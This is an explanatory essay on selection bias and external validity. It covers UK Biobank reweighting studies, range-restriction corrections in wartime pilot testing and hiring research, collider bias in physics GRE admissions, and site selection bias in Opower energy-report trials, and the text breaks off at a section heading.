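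*Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* summarizes the argument that studying several unrepresentative groups, such as separate age bands, is often more useful than studying one representative sample, because pooling the groups may hide an effect. For example, a treatment that helps the young exactly as much as it harms the old would show no average effect in a population with equal numbers of each. In *When it comes to scientific inference* (2013), a reply to commentators, Rothman and his co-authors endorsed the complaint that the usual idea of external validity "confuses statistical inference with scientific inference". Statistical inference generalizes from a sample to the population it came from, while scientific inference uses observations to explain how something works.

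This is a strong argument about effect modification. By comparing contrasting groups, researchers can learn what an effect depends on and then work out what it will be in a new population. The argument is less helpful against collider bias, where the association is wrong even for the people studied. Rothman did not deny that this can happen. In *Perils and potentials of self-selected entry to epidemiological studies and surveys* (2016), he and several colleagues agreed that selection bias may arise in groups recruited over the internet, but said that a lack of representativeness was not the underlying problem. His critics could agree, since some unrepresentative samples cause no bias, but researchers need data to find out whether UK Biobank is one of them.

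Batty, Gale and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank*, ran the most direct test that supports it. They compared UK Biobank with 18 English and Scottish health surveys of 89,895 participants of the same ages, in which an average of 68% of those invited took part. National death records covered both groups. They examined 23 well-established associations between a risk factor and a cause of death, using hazard ratios, which compare death rates over time.

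In UK Biobank, people who had ever smoked died of cardiovascular disease at 2.04 times the rate of people who had never smoked, compared with 1.99 times in the surveys. All the expected associations appeared in both sources and pointed the same way, though some differed in size. In UK Biobank, smoking was more weakly associated with lung cancer deaths, and high blood pressure with cardiovascular deaths, while existing heart disease was a stronger predictor. UK Biobank's participation rate was less than a tenth of that in the surveys, but this made little difference to most of the results.

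This evidence has limits. The researchers chose associations that were already well known, many of them large. Nearly a third of the people invited to the comparison surveys also didn't take part, so the two sources could share some of the same bias. Every outcome was a death after enrolment, which can't affect the decision to enrol, although the illness that leads to it can. By contrast, two characteristics that people already have when they are invited, such as poor health and unemployment, can both affect that decision directly.

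### Giving the missing people more weight

Researchers can try to undo the selection by reweighting the volunteers. If 2% of one group joined and 10% of another, each volunteer from the first group counts five times as much as each volunteer from the second. Estimating the chances of joining is difficult because it requires data about people who did not join.

van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, got these data from the 2011 UK Census, which had a 95% response rate. From a random 5% sample of its records they kept people of the right age who lived near the assessment centres, which left 687,491. They then predicted who would be in UK Biobank rather than in this Census group, using such things as age, sex, education, employment, region, home ownership, number of cars and self-reported health.

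They also used the Census, as something close to the truth, to check 21 associations between pairs of these characteristics. All 21 were different in UK Biobank. In the Census, people in poor health were about 50 percentage points less likely than others to have paid work, while in UK Biobank the gap was 30 points. The association between age and health reversed, apparently because the older people who volunteered were unusually fit. People born before 1950 were about 5 points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the Census, but about half a point less likely in UK Biobank.

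Reweighting removed an average of 87% of the bias in associations between yes-or-no characteristics such as these. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tested the weights on the same characteristics they had used to build them. When they repeated the test for each association with both of its characteristics left out of the weights, reweighting still removed about 69% of the bias. The second figure is more useful to a researcher whose own variables are not in the Census.

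The Census contains no deaths, so the mortality estimates could not be checked against it. Most associations between lifestyle and death changed little after weighting, as Stamatakis and colleagues had found in 2021 with weights from a smaller survey, and as one would expect from Batty's comparison. Physical inactivity was an exception. Compared with people who exercised for more than seven and a half hours a week, people who did none died at 1.34 times the rate before weighting and 2.03 times the rate afterwards. If the weighted figure is closer to the truth, the unweighted figure missed about two thirds of the excess risk.

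Weighting also makes the estimates less certain, because the results depend heavily on the few people with large weights. Van Alten and colleagues calculated that, after weighting, the 491,268 volunteers they analysed provided about as much information as a representative sample of 157,000, or 32% as many people.

### Weighted genetic studies

Schoeler, Speed and colleagues had already applied weights to genetic research in *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (2023). They compared the volunteers with 21,816 people from the Health Survey for England on 14 variables, including smoking, drinking, income and body weight, and then examined 19 traits.

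Weighting substantially changed some genetic correlations, which measure how far the same variants influence two traits. The correlation between insomnia and risk-taking rose from 0.02 to 0.31, and the correlation between smoking and body mass index fell from 0.27 to 0.13. But the average change was only 0.07, and just 5 of 153 pairs differed by more than chance could easily explain. In Mendelian randomization, which uses inherited variants as a natural experiment, weighting clearly changed 2 of 234 estimates of causal effects: the effect of education on body mass index and the effect of smoking on eating fruit. Estimates for social and behavioural traits changed more than those for physical traits such as blood pressure. Few estimates changed direction, and none of those changes was statistically clear.

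With so many comparisons, a few large changes will appear by chance, particularly since weighting makes every estimate noisier. The results give more reason to worry about research on education, diet and smoking than to distrust UK Biobank in general.

van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*, repeated the exercise with the Census weights, ten traits and 376,900 people, and reached a less reassuring conclusion. Looking at variants that studies outside UK Biobank had already identified, they found that weighting increased the estimated effects by 11% for years of education, 18% for weekly alcoholic drinks and 2% for height. For breast cancer, the effects shrank by 16%. Heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that the measured variants account for, rose from 14.8% to 17.8% for education and from 0.5% to 4.3%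 for type 1 diabetes. Weighting also turned up four apparently new genetic associations, three of them with diabetes, but no earlier study had seen them and the researchers advised against following them up in the laboratory yet. The eightfold jump for diabetes deserves similar caution.

The two teams disagree about the direction in which weighting shifts the estimates. In the earlier study, weighting more often made the effects of genetic variants smaller, and where heritability clearly changed, it usually fell. Van Alten and colleagues attribute the difference to their much larger reference group, the Census's higher response rate and the inclusion of region, which strongly predicts who joined. These are real advantages, but the earlier study's survey recorded smoking, drinking and body weight, and the Census did not. The Census weights are therefore not obviously better for a question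 about smoking.

### When the causes of joining were not measured

Weights can correct only for recorded differences. In an invented population of 10,000 people who are identical on every Census variable, half exercise and half have back pain. The two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 2,500 people. Exercisers are drawn to health studies, and people in pain hope for a free check-up, so 8% of people with either characteristic or both join, compared with 2% of people with neither.

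The study then has 200 people who exercise and have pain, 200 who only exercise, 200 who only have pain and 50 who have neither. Back pain affects 50% of those who exercise and 80% of those who don't, so exercise seems to prevent it. Weighting does not change this result, because all 650 volunteers have the same Census characteristics and therefore get the same weight. Multiplying every cell of a table by the same number does not change its odds ratio.

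Personality could work in this way in UK Biobank, as van Alten and colleagues acknowledge. Unmeasured causes produce less bias after weighting when they are correlated with measured ones. If conscientious people also tend to have more education, weights based on education remove part of the bias from conscientiousness. That may be why the weights still worked fairly well when the researchers left variables out. But those variables were all of the kind a census collects, so the test provides little evidence about how well the weights correct for personality.

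The same difficulty is more obvious with the COVID-19 tests. UK Biobank holds thousands of facts about the participants who were never tested, so a researcher could estimate each person's chance of being tested and weight accordingly. But the data that Griffith and colleagues used did not include symptoms, which were a main reason for getting a test.

Genetic data can reveal selection that the weights have missed. A person's sex depends on the sex chromosomes, so variants on the other chromosomes should not predict it. Among volunteers they can, if some variants affect men's willingness to join differently from women's. In the 2025 study, these variants accounted for 1.13% of the variation in sex without weighting and 0.95% with the Census weights. The weighted figure was still clearly above zero, so a good deal of selection remained. The survey weights of Schoeler and colleagues did better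 on this test, reducing their figure from 2.1% to 1.2%, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. But their weighted estimate was imprecise, and the two studies' samples and methods differ.

Reweighting also requires overlap: every relevant kind of person in the target population must have some chance of being in the sample. UK Biobank invited nobody who lived far from its mostly urban centres. The Census weights are therefore designed to represent the people it invited, and no weight can make the volunteers represent rural areas where nobody was invited. *Genetic predictors of participation in optional components of UK Biobank* reports that many traits and genetic variants also predict which participants agree to the study's optional parts, so a researcher who uses those parts needs a second set of weights.

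Schoeler and colleagues regard weighting as second best to recruiting a probability sample, in which every person has a known chance of selection. But choosing more carefully whom to invite would not have been enough for UK Biobank, because most of the selection happened when about 95% of the people invited did not join. van Alten and colleagues suggest that future studies telephone people instead of writing to them, pay them to take part, or put extra effort into recruiting the kinds of people least likely to reply. They also recommend asking participants some questions in the same words as a census, so that researchers can at least measure part of the selection afterwards.

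## Pilots and graduate students: judging an entrance test by those admitted

A college or employer that selects people by a test can check whether higher scorers did better, but only among the people it admitted. It doesn't know how the rejected applicants would have done. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces found out how low scorers would do by sending more than a thousand men to pilot training regardless of their test scores.

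*The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947) describes the two stages of the normal screening. Between 25% and 50% of applicants failed the first, a written qualifying examination. Those who passed took a longer set of tests, some on paper and some on apparatus, and psychologists combined the results into a "pilot stanine", a score from 1 to 9. By the end of 1944, the minimum stanines for aircrew training excluded about 70% of the new trainees who took these tests.

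In 1943, recruiters for the experiment signed up 1,311 men aged 18 to 27 who had passed a physical examination and had no criminal record. The men took all the tests, and 42% failed the qualifying examination. The Army left the stanines off their service records so flying instructors could not treat a man differently because of his score. About 20% of the group earned their wings.

The psychologists already had formulas for estimating how well the tests would have predicted success in an unscreened group. According to DuBois, they ran the experiment partly to check the assumptions behind those formulas and partly because they thought real results would persuade laymen better than calculations. Some officers objected that the study might expose defects in a procedure the Army had already accepted.

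Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, compared how well test scores correlated with success in training among 1,036 of these men and among the 136 who would have qualified under the strict standards used at the end of the war. To qualify, a man had to pass the examination and reach a pilot stanine of 7.

| | All 1,036 men | The 136 who qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine | 0.64 | 0.18 |
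| General Information | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instrument Comprehension | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Mechanical Principles | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Complex Coordination | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Finger Dexterity | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The stanine was a good predictor. About half of the men with a stanine of 7 completed the training, and none of the men with a stanine of 1 did. But if the Army had followed only the 136 qualified men, it would have found a weak relationship between the stanine and completing the training, and no relationship for two of the tests that went into the stanine.

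Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, cite the Complex Coordination result, which Thorndike repeated in a 1949 textbook, as a case where selection reversed the sign of a correlation. But a correlation of −0.03 among 136 men can't be distinguished from zero, so it is safer to say that the correlation disappeared.

### The formula for selection on the test

Most of the drop comes from range restriction, as in the first section's typing example. Researchers can calculate the size of this effect if admission depends on the test alone.

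If test scores and later performance are measured in standard deviations among all applicants and have a straight-line relationship, the slope of the line equals r, the correlation between them in that group. An applicant who scores one standard deviation higher will therefore perform r standard deviations better on average. Differences in test scores account for r² of the variance in performance, and everything else accounts for the remaining 1 − r².

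Now admit only the high scorers, and let u be the standard deviation of their test scores divided by that of all applicants. The slope is still r and the other causes still contribute 1 − r², but differences in test scores now contribute only r²u². A correlation equals the slope times the standard deviation of the test, divided by the standard deviation of performance. Among the people admitted it is therefore

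r′ = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If scores follow a bell curve and the top half get in, u is about 0.60. A correlation of 0.5 then becomes (0.5 × 0.60) ÷ √(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.36), or about 0.33. *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) gives the same figure, along with 0.26 if only the top fifth get in and 0.21 if only the top twentieth do.

The usual correction for range restriction works backwards from the people admitted to all applicants by replacing r with r′ and u with 1/u.

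The correction formula can be roughly checked against the pilot data. If stanines followed a bell curve and the 136 qualified men were the top 13%, u would be about 0.42. The formula then predicts that a correlation of 0.64 will fall to 0.33, whereas Thorndike found 0.18. Applied in reverse, it raises 0.18 to about 0.40, still well below 0.64. With so few men, chance could explain much of the gap. The men had also passed a qualifying examination, which this version of the formula does not account for. In addition, the outcome was graduation or failure rather than a score, and Thorndike noted that the type of correlation his team used for such outcomes rests on assumptions incompatible with those of the correction formula.

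### Why the slope survives

The formula assumes that the slope is the same among those admitted as among all applicants. When admission depends on the test alone, either everyone with a given score gets in or nobody does. Average performance at each score above the cutoff is therefore the same among those admitted as it would have been among all applicants, and a line through those averages has the same slope. So the slope is often better to report than the correlation.

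This works only if the relationship is a straight line. Suppose flying requires a minimum level of coordination, but more than the minimum brings little benefit. The slope among admitted men will be nearly flat, which is correct for them but does not describe the men below the cutoff, for whom the test matters most. No formula can detect the change in slope without data from below the cutoff.

The slope also changes if admission depends on anything besides the test. In a simulation of 5,000 people, Dunbar and Linn set the correlation between a test and performance at 0.60 and admitted the top half on a third measure, which had a correlation of 0.90 with the test. Even with such a high correlation, the slope became flatter and the correlation between the test and performance dropped to 0.41 among those admitted. People with low test scores got in only if they had other strengths that the third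 measure picked up, and these strengths raised their performance, which lifted the lower end of the line.

The correction for selection on the test alone brings 0.41 back up only to 0.54. Thorndike's report gives a different formula for this situation, based on work that the statistician Karl Pearson published in 1903. Let t be the test, y performance and z the measure that decided who got in. All three correlations on the right come from the people admitted, and k is 1/u² − 1, where u is now the ratio of standard deviations for z:

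r = (r_ty + k × r_tz × r_yz) ÷ √((1 + k × r_tz²)(1 + k × r_yz²))

In the simulation, this gives 0.59, almost exactly the true value. Selection on z had removed the part of the relationship between test and performance that runs through z, and the formula adds it back.

The difference between the two kinds of selection can mislead anyone comparing an old test with a new one. In another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, the test used for admission has a correlation of 0.50 with performance among all applicants, and a second test, not used for admission, has a correlation of 0.45. When fewer than about 60% of applicants are admitted, the second test has the higher correlation among those admitted. With 5% admitted, the correlations are 0.21 for the admission test and 0.30 for the second test. An employer who tries out a new test on existing staff may therefore replace the better test only because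 it was used to select those staff, which lowered its correlation with performance among them.

### What the corrections assume

Both formulas require the relationships with the selection measure to be linear over the whole range, including the part where nobody was admitted. They also require performance to vary equally around the line at every level of that measure. The researcher must also know what admission depended on and how widely that measure varied among applicants.

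Some psychologists have thought that the corrections require too much of the data. Carretta and Ree quote a 1976 judgment that "the safest recourse is to not use them", but they disagree and cite two large studies. In one, from 1981, researchers reviewed more than 700 validity studies and concluded that corrected correlations were usually still too low, but less misleading than uncorrected ones. In the other, researchers applied artificial cutoffs to the scores of 147,288 US Navy recruits, ranging from keeping everyone to keeping only the top 10%. Every corrected figure was closer to the true one than the uncorrected figure was, even where the data broke the assumptions, though accuracy fell as the cutoff became stricter.

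Corrected figures are also less certain than they look. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants to a medical school that admitted people on the sum of a test score and school grades. When 10% were admitted, the formula for selection on a third measure was nearly right on average, but in 95% of runs its estimates ranged from 0.24 too low to 0.15 too high. The formula for selection on the test alone gave estimates that were 0.14 too low on average. Newer methods that fill in rejected applicants' missing outcomes did about as well as the better formula, but they too work only if the researcher has recorded whatever decided admission.

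The choice of comparison group can also cause an error in the opposite direction. Carretta and Ree give the example of a law school that corrects its figures using the spread of scores among everyone in the country who takes the admission test. The school's own applicants probably vary less than that, so the correction will be too large. A similar dispute over how much the samples had been restricted has cast doubt on the best-known findings in hiring research.

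### Had hiring research corrected too much?

Psychologists who study hiring call the correlation between test scores and later job performance the test's validity. (This is different from the internal and external validity of a study.) Starting in the late 1970s, John Hunter and Frank Schmidt pooled hundreds of validity studies and corrected the results for range restriction and the unreliability of supervisors' ratings. They concluded that tests of general mental ability were among the best predictors of performance in almost any job.

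Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, describe Hunter's analysis of 515 studies of a US Department of Labor aptitude test. The 38,620 people tested were workers and trainees, and none of the studies reported how widely scores varied among applicants. Hunter estimated the variation in the whole American workforce instead and got an average u of 0.67 for studies of job performance.

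A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences refused to make this correction because it did not accept that applicants for a particular job vary as much as the whole workforce. Later research partly vindicated Hunter, finding that the spread of scores among applicants for specific jobs was only 3% to 10% smaller than in the nation. But a more recent analysis of the same test put u between 0.85 and 0.89 within three racial and ethnic groups, which implies much less restriction than 0.67 does.

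The size of the correction depends a good deal on u. If a study found a correlation of 0.25 among workers, the correction would raise it to 0.36 with a u of 0.67, but only to 0.28 with a u of 0.87.

For a long time, published estimates of validity rose. Hunter's original figures were 0.56 for highly complex jobs, 0.50 for jobs of medium complexity and 0.39 for simple ones. Schmidt and his colleagues later applied a new correction for indirect selection, which raised them to 0.68, 0.62 and 0.50.

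Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that many of these corrections were too large because earlier meta-analyses had often taken a value of u that described restriction in predictive studies and applied it to concurrent studies as well. In a predictive study, an employer tests applicants, hires some of them and measures their performance later. In a concurrent study, researchers test people who already have the job, and the employer usually did not use that test to hire them. Any restriction in their scores comes indirectly, from whatever the employer used instead.

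Indirect selection narrows the spread of test scores surprisingly little. Suppose an employer hired the top tenth of applicants on an interview whose ratings correlate 0.5 with the test. The standard deviation of test scores among those hired would still be 89% of that among all applicants. Sackett and colleagues therefore recommended making no correction in concurrent studies unless there is a credible estimate of how much selection narrowed the scores.

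The revision lowered the estimated validity of general mental ability from 0.51, the figure in Schmidt and Hunter's widely cited 1998 summary, to 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, had the highest revised validity, at 0.42. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), quotes Sackett calling the work "the most important paper of my career". Sackett, Zhang and colleagues then explained what the new figures mean for employers in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023).

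*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the advice to leave concurrent studies uncorrected. Other critics said most of the revised estimates were essentially the old ones without the correction. They also complained that the revision did not separate simple jobs from complex ones, although mental ability predicts performance better in complex jobs.

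The spread of test scores alone can understate the bias. In the interview example, suppose the interview, the test and job performance all correlate at 0.5 with each other among applicants. Among the people hired, the correlation between the test and performance falls to 0.37, a loss of about a quarter, even though the standard deviation of the test drops by only 11%. Selecting by interview narrows the range of performance as well as test scores. Leaving the study uncorrected therefore gives an estimate that is too low, and correcting it with a u taken from predictive studies may give one that is too high. An accurate correction requires knowing how employers hired these people decades ago, which most of the studies never recorded.

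Newer data have not brought the estimate for mental ability back up. In 2024 Sackett and another group of co-authors pooled 113 studies from this century and estimated a validity of about 0.22 after correction. But jobs have changed since Hunter's studies, so the lower figure does not show which side was right about the older data.

### Physics departments and the GRE

Applicants to US doctoral programmes in physics traditionally took the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), with general tests of verbal and quantitative reasoning and a separate test in physics. In *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups but fail to predict doctoral completion*, Casey Miller and colleagues (2019) examined about one in eight of the students in these programmes between 2000 and 2010. In all four of their statistical models, undergraduate grades predicted who finished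 the doctorate. The quantitative test did so in two, and the verbal and physics tests in none. The researchers concluded that the tests predict completion less well than admissions committees presume. They also concluded that relying heavily on the tests keeps out underrepresented groups, which can be true whether or not the tests predict anything.

The data included only admitted students. Physics departments consider test scores, grades, research experience and letters of recommendation, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This compensatory selection distorts the results more than a simple cutoff would.

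The table below divides 900 hypothetical applicants by test score and research experience, with 100 in each cell. Each cell shows the percentage who would complete a doctorate if admitted. Every step up in test score adds 10 percentage points, and every step up in research experience adds 20.

| | Weak research | Medium research | Strong research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low test score | 20% | 40% | 60% |
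| Medium test score | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| High test score | 40% | 60% | 80% |

In the whole applicant pool, 40% of low scorers, 50% of medium scorers and 60% of high scorers would finish. Suppose the departments give each applicant 0, 1 or 2 points for the test and 0, 1 or 2 for research, and admit everyone with at least 2 points in total. Low scorers get in only with strong research, and 60% of them finish. Medium scorers need medium or strong research, and they finish at rates of 50% and 70%, which average 60%. High scorers get in with any research record, and 60% of them also finish, so test scores don't predict which admitted students will finish.

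Test scores still vary widely in this group, which has 100 low scorers, 200 medium scorers and 300 high scorers. The standard deviation of the scores is 91% of its value in the whole pool, so a researcher who looked only at the spread would conclude that range restriction was a minor problem. Correcting for selection on the test would not help either, because the correction leaves a correlation of zero unchanged.

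A small change to the invented figures reverses the relationship. If each step in research adds 30 points instead of 20, and the weakest cell starts at 10%, the completion rates over the whole pool are still 40%, 50% and 60%. But among admitted students they are 70% for low scorers, 65% for medium scorers and 60% for high scorers, so higher scores appear to reduce completion even though the test is valid.

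Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated how much this kind of selection lowers the correlation between two qualifications. When they admitted the top half on the sum of two measures with a correlation of 0.50, the correlation among those admitted was 0.05, and the usual correction raised it only to 0.07. When the two measures were unrelated before selection, the correlation became −0.47. Admission is a collider here, as in the first section's example of two traits. When they instead set a separate minimum for each measure and admitted the same share of people, the correlation fell only from 0.50 to 0.35, because a high score on one measure could no longer make up for a low score on the other.

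The effect also appeared among 1,787 medical and dental students in Belgium, who had passed an entrance examination that combined several tests. About 30% of candidates passed. Among the students, scores on the science test and the cognitive ability test had a correlation of only 0.13, which is unusually low for two such tests. Because the researchers had the combined scores that decided admission, they could correct for selection on those scores, which raised the estimate to 0.46. Correcting for selection on a single test would have given 0.16.

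Looking only at admitted students weakens the correlation between an entrance test and later success. In one of Zimmermann and colleagues' simulated medical schools, test scores and school grades were unrelated among applicants but had a correlation of −0.71 among the 20% admitted. The correlation between the test and success in the course fell from 0.57 to 0.37, because admitted students with low test scores tended to have excellent grades, which partly made up for their lower scores.

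### Weissman's critique and the response

In 2020, Michael Weissman, a physicist at the University of Illinois, published *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, a critique of the physics study. He complained that the researchers had treated the lack of a statistically significant result as if it showed that the tests had no predictive value. He also objected that they had put overlapping tests into the same model. The model then estimates what each test adds to the others, so each may look unimportant even if together they predict completion well. His other objections concerned range restriction and how the study adjusted for the rank of each student's department.

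The last objection follows from compensatory selection. The rank of a student's department depends partly on the student's test scores and partly on their other strengths, so comparing students in similarly ranked departments conditions on a collider.

In the first version of the invented pool, suppose that higher-ranked departments admit everyone with 3 or 4 points and lower-ranked departments admit those with exactly 2. In the lower-ranked departments, the low scorers all have strong research and the high scorers all have weak research, so 60% of low scorers, 50% of medium scorers and 40% of high scorers finish. In the higher-ranked departments, 70% of both medium and high scorers finish. A higher test score therefore appears to make no difference in the higher-ranked departments and to reduce completion in the lower-ranked ones, although it raises the completion rate by 10 percentage points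 among students with the same research record.

Miller and colleagues replied that their analysis was sound and that overlap between the tests had not seriously inflated the uncertainty. They ran a new model that accounted for differences between individual programmes instead of department rank, and the result for the physics test hardly changed. They also reported that range restriction was not an issue for the physics and verbal tests and only a minor one for the quantitative test.

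The point about overlap answers part of Weissman's case, but the other two replies don't resolve the main problem. A model that allows for differences between programmes still compares students largely with others in the same programme, and the programme a student attends depends on the same mixture of strengths as the programme's rank does. Agreement between the two models is therefore weak evidence against collider bias. The wide spread of scores is also weak evidence, because the correlation in the invented pool was zero even though the spread was 91% of the original.

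This critique does not show that the GRE predicts completion well. Compensatory selection hides the test's predictive value only if the strengths that got low scorers admitted, such as research experience and good letters, also help students finish. If they don't, the slope among admitted students is correct. The critique therefore relies on committees being fairly good at spotting promise in other ways. The study adjusted for undergraduate grades, which removes the part of the problem that comes from grades, but it had no data on letters or research experience. Its results are therefore consistent with either a test that predicts little or a useful test whose value the admissions process has concealed.

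A department could find out more by collecting test scores but keeping them from the admissions committee, much as the Army kept stanines from its flying instructors. It would not have to admit a thousand people regardless of their qualifications. Applicants with low scores would no longer need other strengths to make up for them. If the committee in the first invented pool admitted everyone with medium or strong research, 50% of the admitted low scorers, 60% of the medium scorers and 70% of the high scorers would finish, showing the full 10-point difference between score levels.

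## Home energy reports: early trial sites and later ones

Opower, an American company, worked with electric utilities to send households a two-page letter called a Home Energy Report. The front compared the household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size, and the back offered tips for using less. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, examined whether the first trials of these letters predicted the results of later ones. The trials were large and the letter was nearly the same everywhere, so conditions for prediction were unusually good. Even so, the savings predicted from the early trials were about a third larger than those the later sites achieved.

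### Ten early trials and 101 later ones

By February 2013, Opower had started 111 randomized trials at 58 utilities, covering 8.6 million households, or about one in twelve in the United States. A site is a group of one utility's customers who entered a trial together, so a utility could have several sites. At each site, a randomly chosen group of households got the letters, and analysts compared their electricity use over the first year with that of a control group. Households got the letters without signing up and could call the utility to opt out, which only about 0.6% did in the first year.

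At the first ten sites, which had 508,295 households, the letters cut electricity use by 1.67%. At the next 101 sites, they cut it by 1.26%. Both figures include a small adjustment for how often the letters went out. The difference of 0.41 percentage points is more than five times its standard error, so chance does not explain it.

Faulty randomization does not explain the error either. At nine of the first ten sites, the households that got letters and those that did not had used similar amounts of electricity beforehand, and leaving out the tenth site hardly changed the result. The 1.67% figure was therefore about right for the households in those trials. In the first section's terms, the trials had internal validity, and the error came from the difference between the effect in the sample and the effect in the target. Randomizing households within a site can't remove this difference, because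 it doesn't affect which sites hold trials.

Allcott calls the problem site selection bias. It occurs when a site's chance of adopting or testing a programme is correlated with how well the programme works there.

Giving up randomization to study more sites would have made the forecasts worse. When Allcott ignored the control groups at the first ten sites and compared electricity use before and after the letters, adjusting for weather, the apparent saving was 2.92%. When he used other utilities in the same state as the comparison, it was 2.88%. Both estimates differed from the true saving at those sites by about three times as much as the early trials' result differed from the later one.

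### Which utilities and customers came first

Opower's founders talked to 50 to 100 utilities to sign up the first ten. They began with personal contacts and utilities that seemed likely to be interested. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to join early, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. Allcott measured local preferences using income, education, hybrid car ownership, votes for the Democratic and Green parties, and similar data.

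For-profit utilities mostly waited to send the letters until they had worked elsewhere and states had tightened their conservation rules. Other things being equal, for-profit utilities' customers cut their energy use by about half a percentage point less than customers of rural cooperatives and similar non-profit utilities, perhaps because they paid less attention to what their utility sent them.

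Within a utility, the first letters often went to heavy users, who have more electricity use to cut. When a utility added another site, households there saved 0.09 percentage points less on average than those at the site before. Differences in household electricity use accounted for about a third of this decline.

This pattern could arise without anyone manipulating the trials. Starting with the customers most likely to respond makes sense on a limited budget, and early on neither Opower nor the utilities knew much about where the letters would work best.

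Medical trials can have the same problem. In the 1990s, two large trials of an operation for a hardened neck artery accepted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. After the trials reported good results, use of the operation nearly doubled. Allcott cites Wennberg and colleagues (1998), who found that significantly more patients died at hospitals outside the trials.

Site selection can also make early results too low. An organization willing to test a new programme may already run several similar ones, which leaves less for the new programme to improve. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) cites an analysis by Bell and colleagues of a federal reading programme, whose average effect was smaller in hand-picked groups of school districts than in all the districts that received funding. Forecasters therefore can't correct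 for site selection by always lowering early estimates.

### How to carry an effect to a new population

If the sample and the target contain different mixes of people, researchers can estimate the effect separately in each relevant group and then average the results using the target's mix:

effect in the target = sum over all groups of (effect in the group × the group's share of the target)

Suppose, with invented figures, that letters cut electricity use by 3% in high-use homes and by 1% in other homes.

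| | Saving | Share of sample | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-use homes | 3% | 80% | 30% |
| Other homes | 1% | 20% | 70% |

If every home counts equally, the average saving in the trial is (0.8 × 3%) + (0.2 × 1%) = 2.6%. In the target population, we should expect (0.3 × 3%) + (0.7 × 1%) = 1.6%. Reweighting the trial homes, as researchers did with UK Biobank's volunteers, also gives 1.6%. Each high-use home then counts as 0.375 of a home and each other home as 3.5.

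The calculation is right only if researchers have measured every effect modifier that is distributed differently in the sample and the target. Suppose half of the trial's high-use homes belong to environmentalists, who save 5%, and the other half save 1%. These homes still save 3% on average. But if environmentalists own only a tenth of the high-use homes in the target, those homes will save 1.4% on average, and the target as a whole will save about 1.1% instead of 1.6%. A researcher who recorded electricity use but not environmentalism could not detect this error from the trial data.

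Overlap is also required, and UK Biobank lacked it for rural areas. If the trial had included only high-use homes, it would have provided no estimate for the other 70% of the target population.

The effect within each group must also be the same in both places. It may differ even when researchers have recorded everything relevant about the households. Customers in one town may distrust their utility and throw its letters away unopened, or the utility there may send letters less often. Allcott therefore defines a site by its population, the treatment as people there carry it out, and the local economic environment.

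### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a way to decide when such a calculation is justified. In their main example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only difference that matters, the formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

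Here do(x) means that an experimenter sets the treatment to x, y is the outcome, and z is an age group. The asterisk marks New York, and Σ means the sum over all age groups. The first term on the right comes from the Los Angeles trial. The second is each age group's share of New York's population, which a census can supply.

Now suppose that nobody recorded age, but both cities have data on language skills, which are correlated with age and don't influence the treatment's effect. If New Yorkers have better language skills, it isn't clear whether to adjust for the difference. Some adjustment is needed if New Yorkers are older, but not if they just learn those skills earlier in life.

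An invented example shows what can go wrong in the second case. Half the people in each city are old and half are young, and the treatment improves a health score by 10 points in the old and 2 in the young, so the average benefit is 6 points in both cities. In Los Angeles, 80% of the old and 20% of the young have good language skills, so the average benefit is 8.4 points among people with good skills and 3.6 among the rest. In New York, 90% of the old and 70% of the young have good skills, or 80% overall. Adjusting the Los Angeles results for language skill therefore predicts a benefit of (0.8 × 8.4) + (0.2 × 3.6), or about 7.4 points, for New York, while the unadjusted Los Angeles average correctly predicts 6.

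A selection diagram shows the difference between the two cases. It is a causal diagram with extra nodes, labelled S, that point to every variable whose causes may work differently in the two populations. If the cities differ in age, the diagram contains S → age → outcome. If they differ in how people of a given age acquire language skills, it contains S → language skills ← age → outcome. Language skills are a collider on the second path, so the path is closed unless the researcher adjusts for them.

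The researcher first erases any arrows in the diagram that point to the treatment, because a randomized trial removes those influences. The formula is valid if some set of measured characteristics, all determined before treatment, closes every path from S to the outcome when the treatment is also held fixed. Age does this in the first diagram. In the second, the path is already closed, so no adjustment is needed. If S points directly to the outcome, no measured characteristic can close the path, and the trial's result can't be carried over in this way.

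Leaving out an S node is a strong assumption, as is leaving out any other arrow. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method requires enough background knowledge to say where two populations may differ. A researcher with no such knowledge would have to draw an S node pointing to every variable, and could then learn nothing about one population from an experiment in the other.

### Why adjustment did not rescue the Opower forecast

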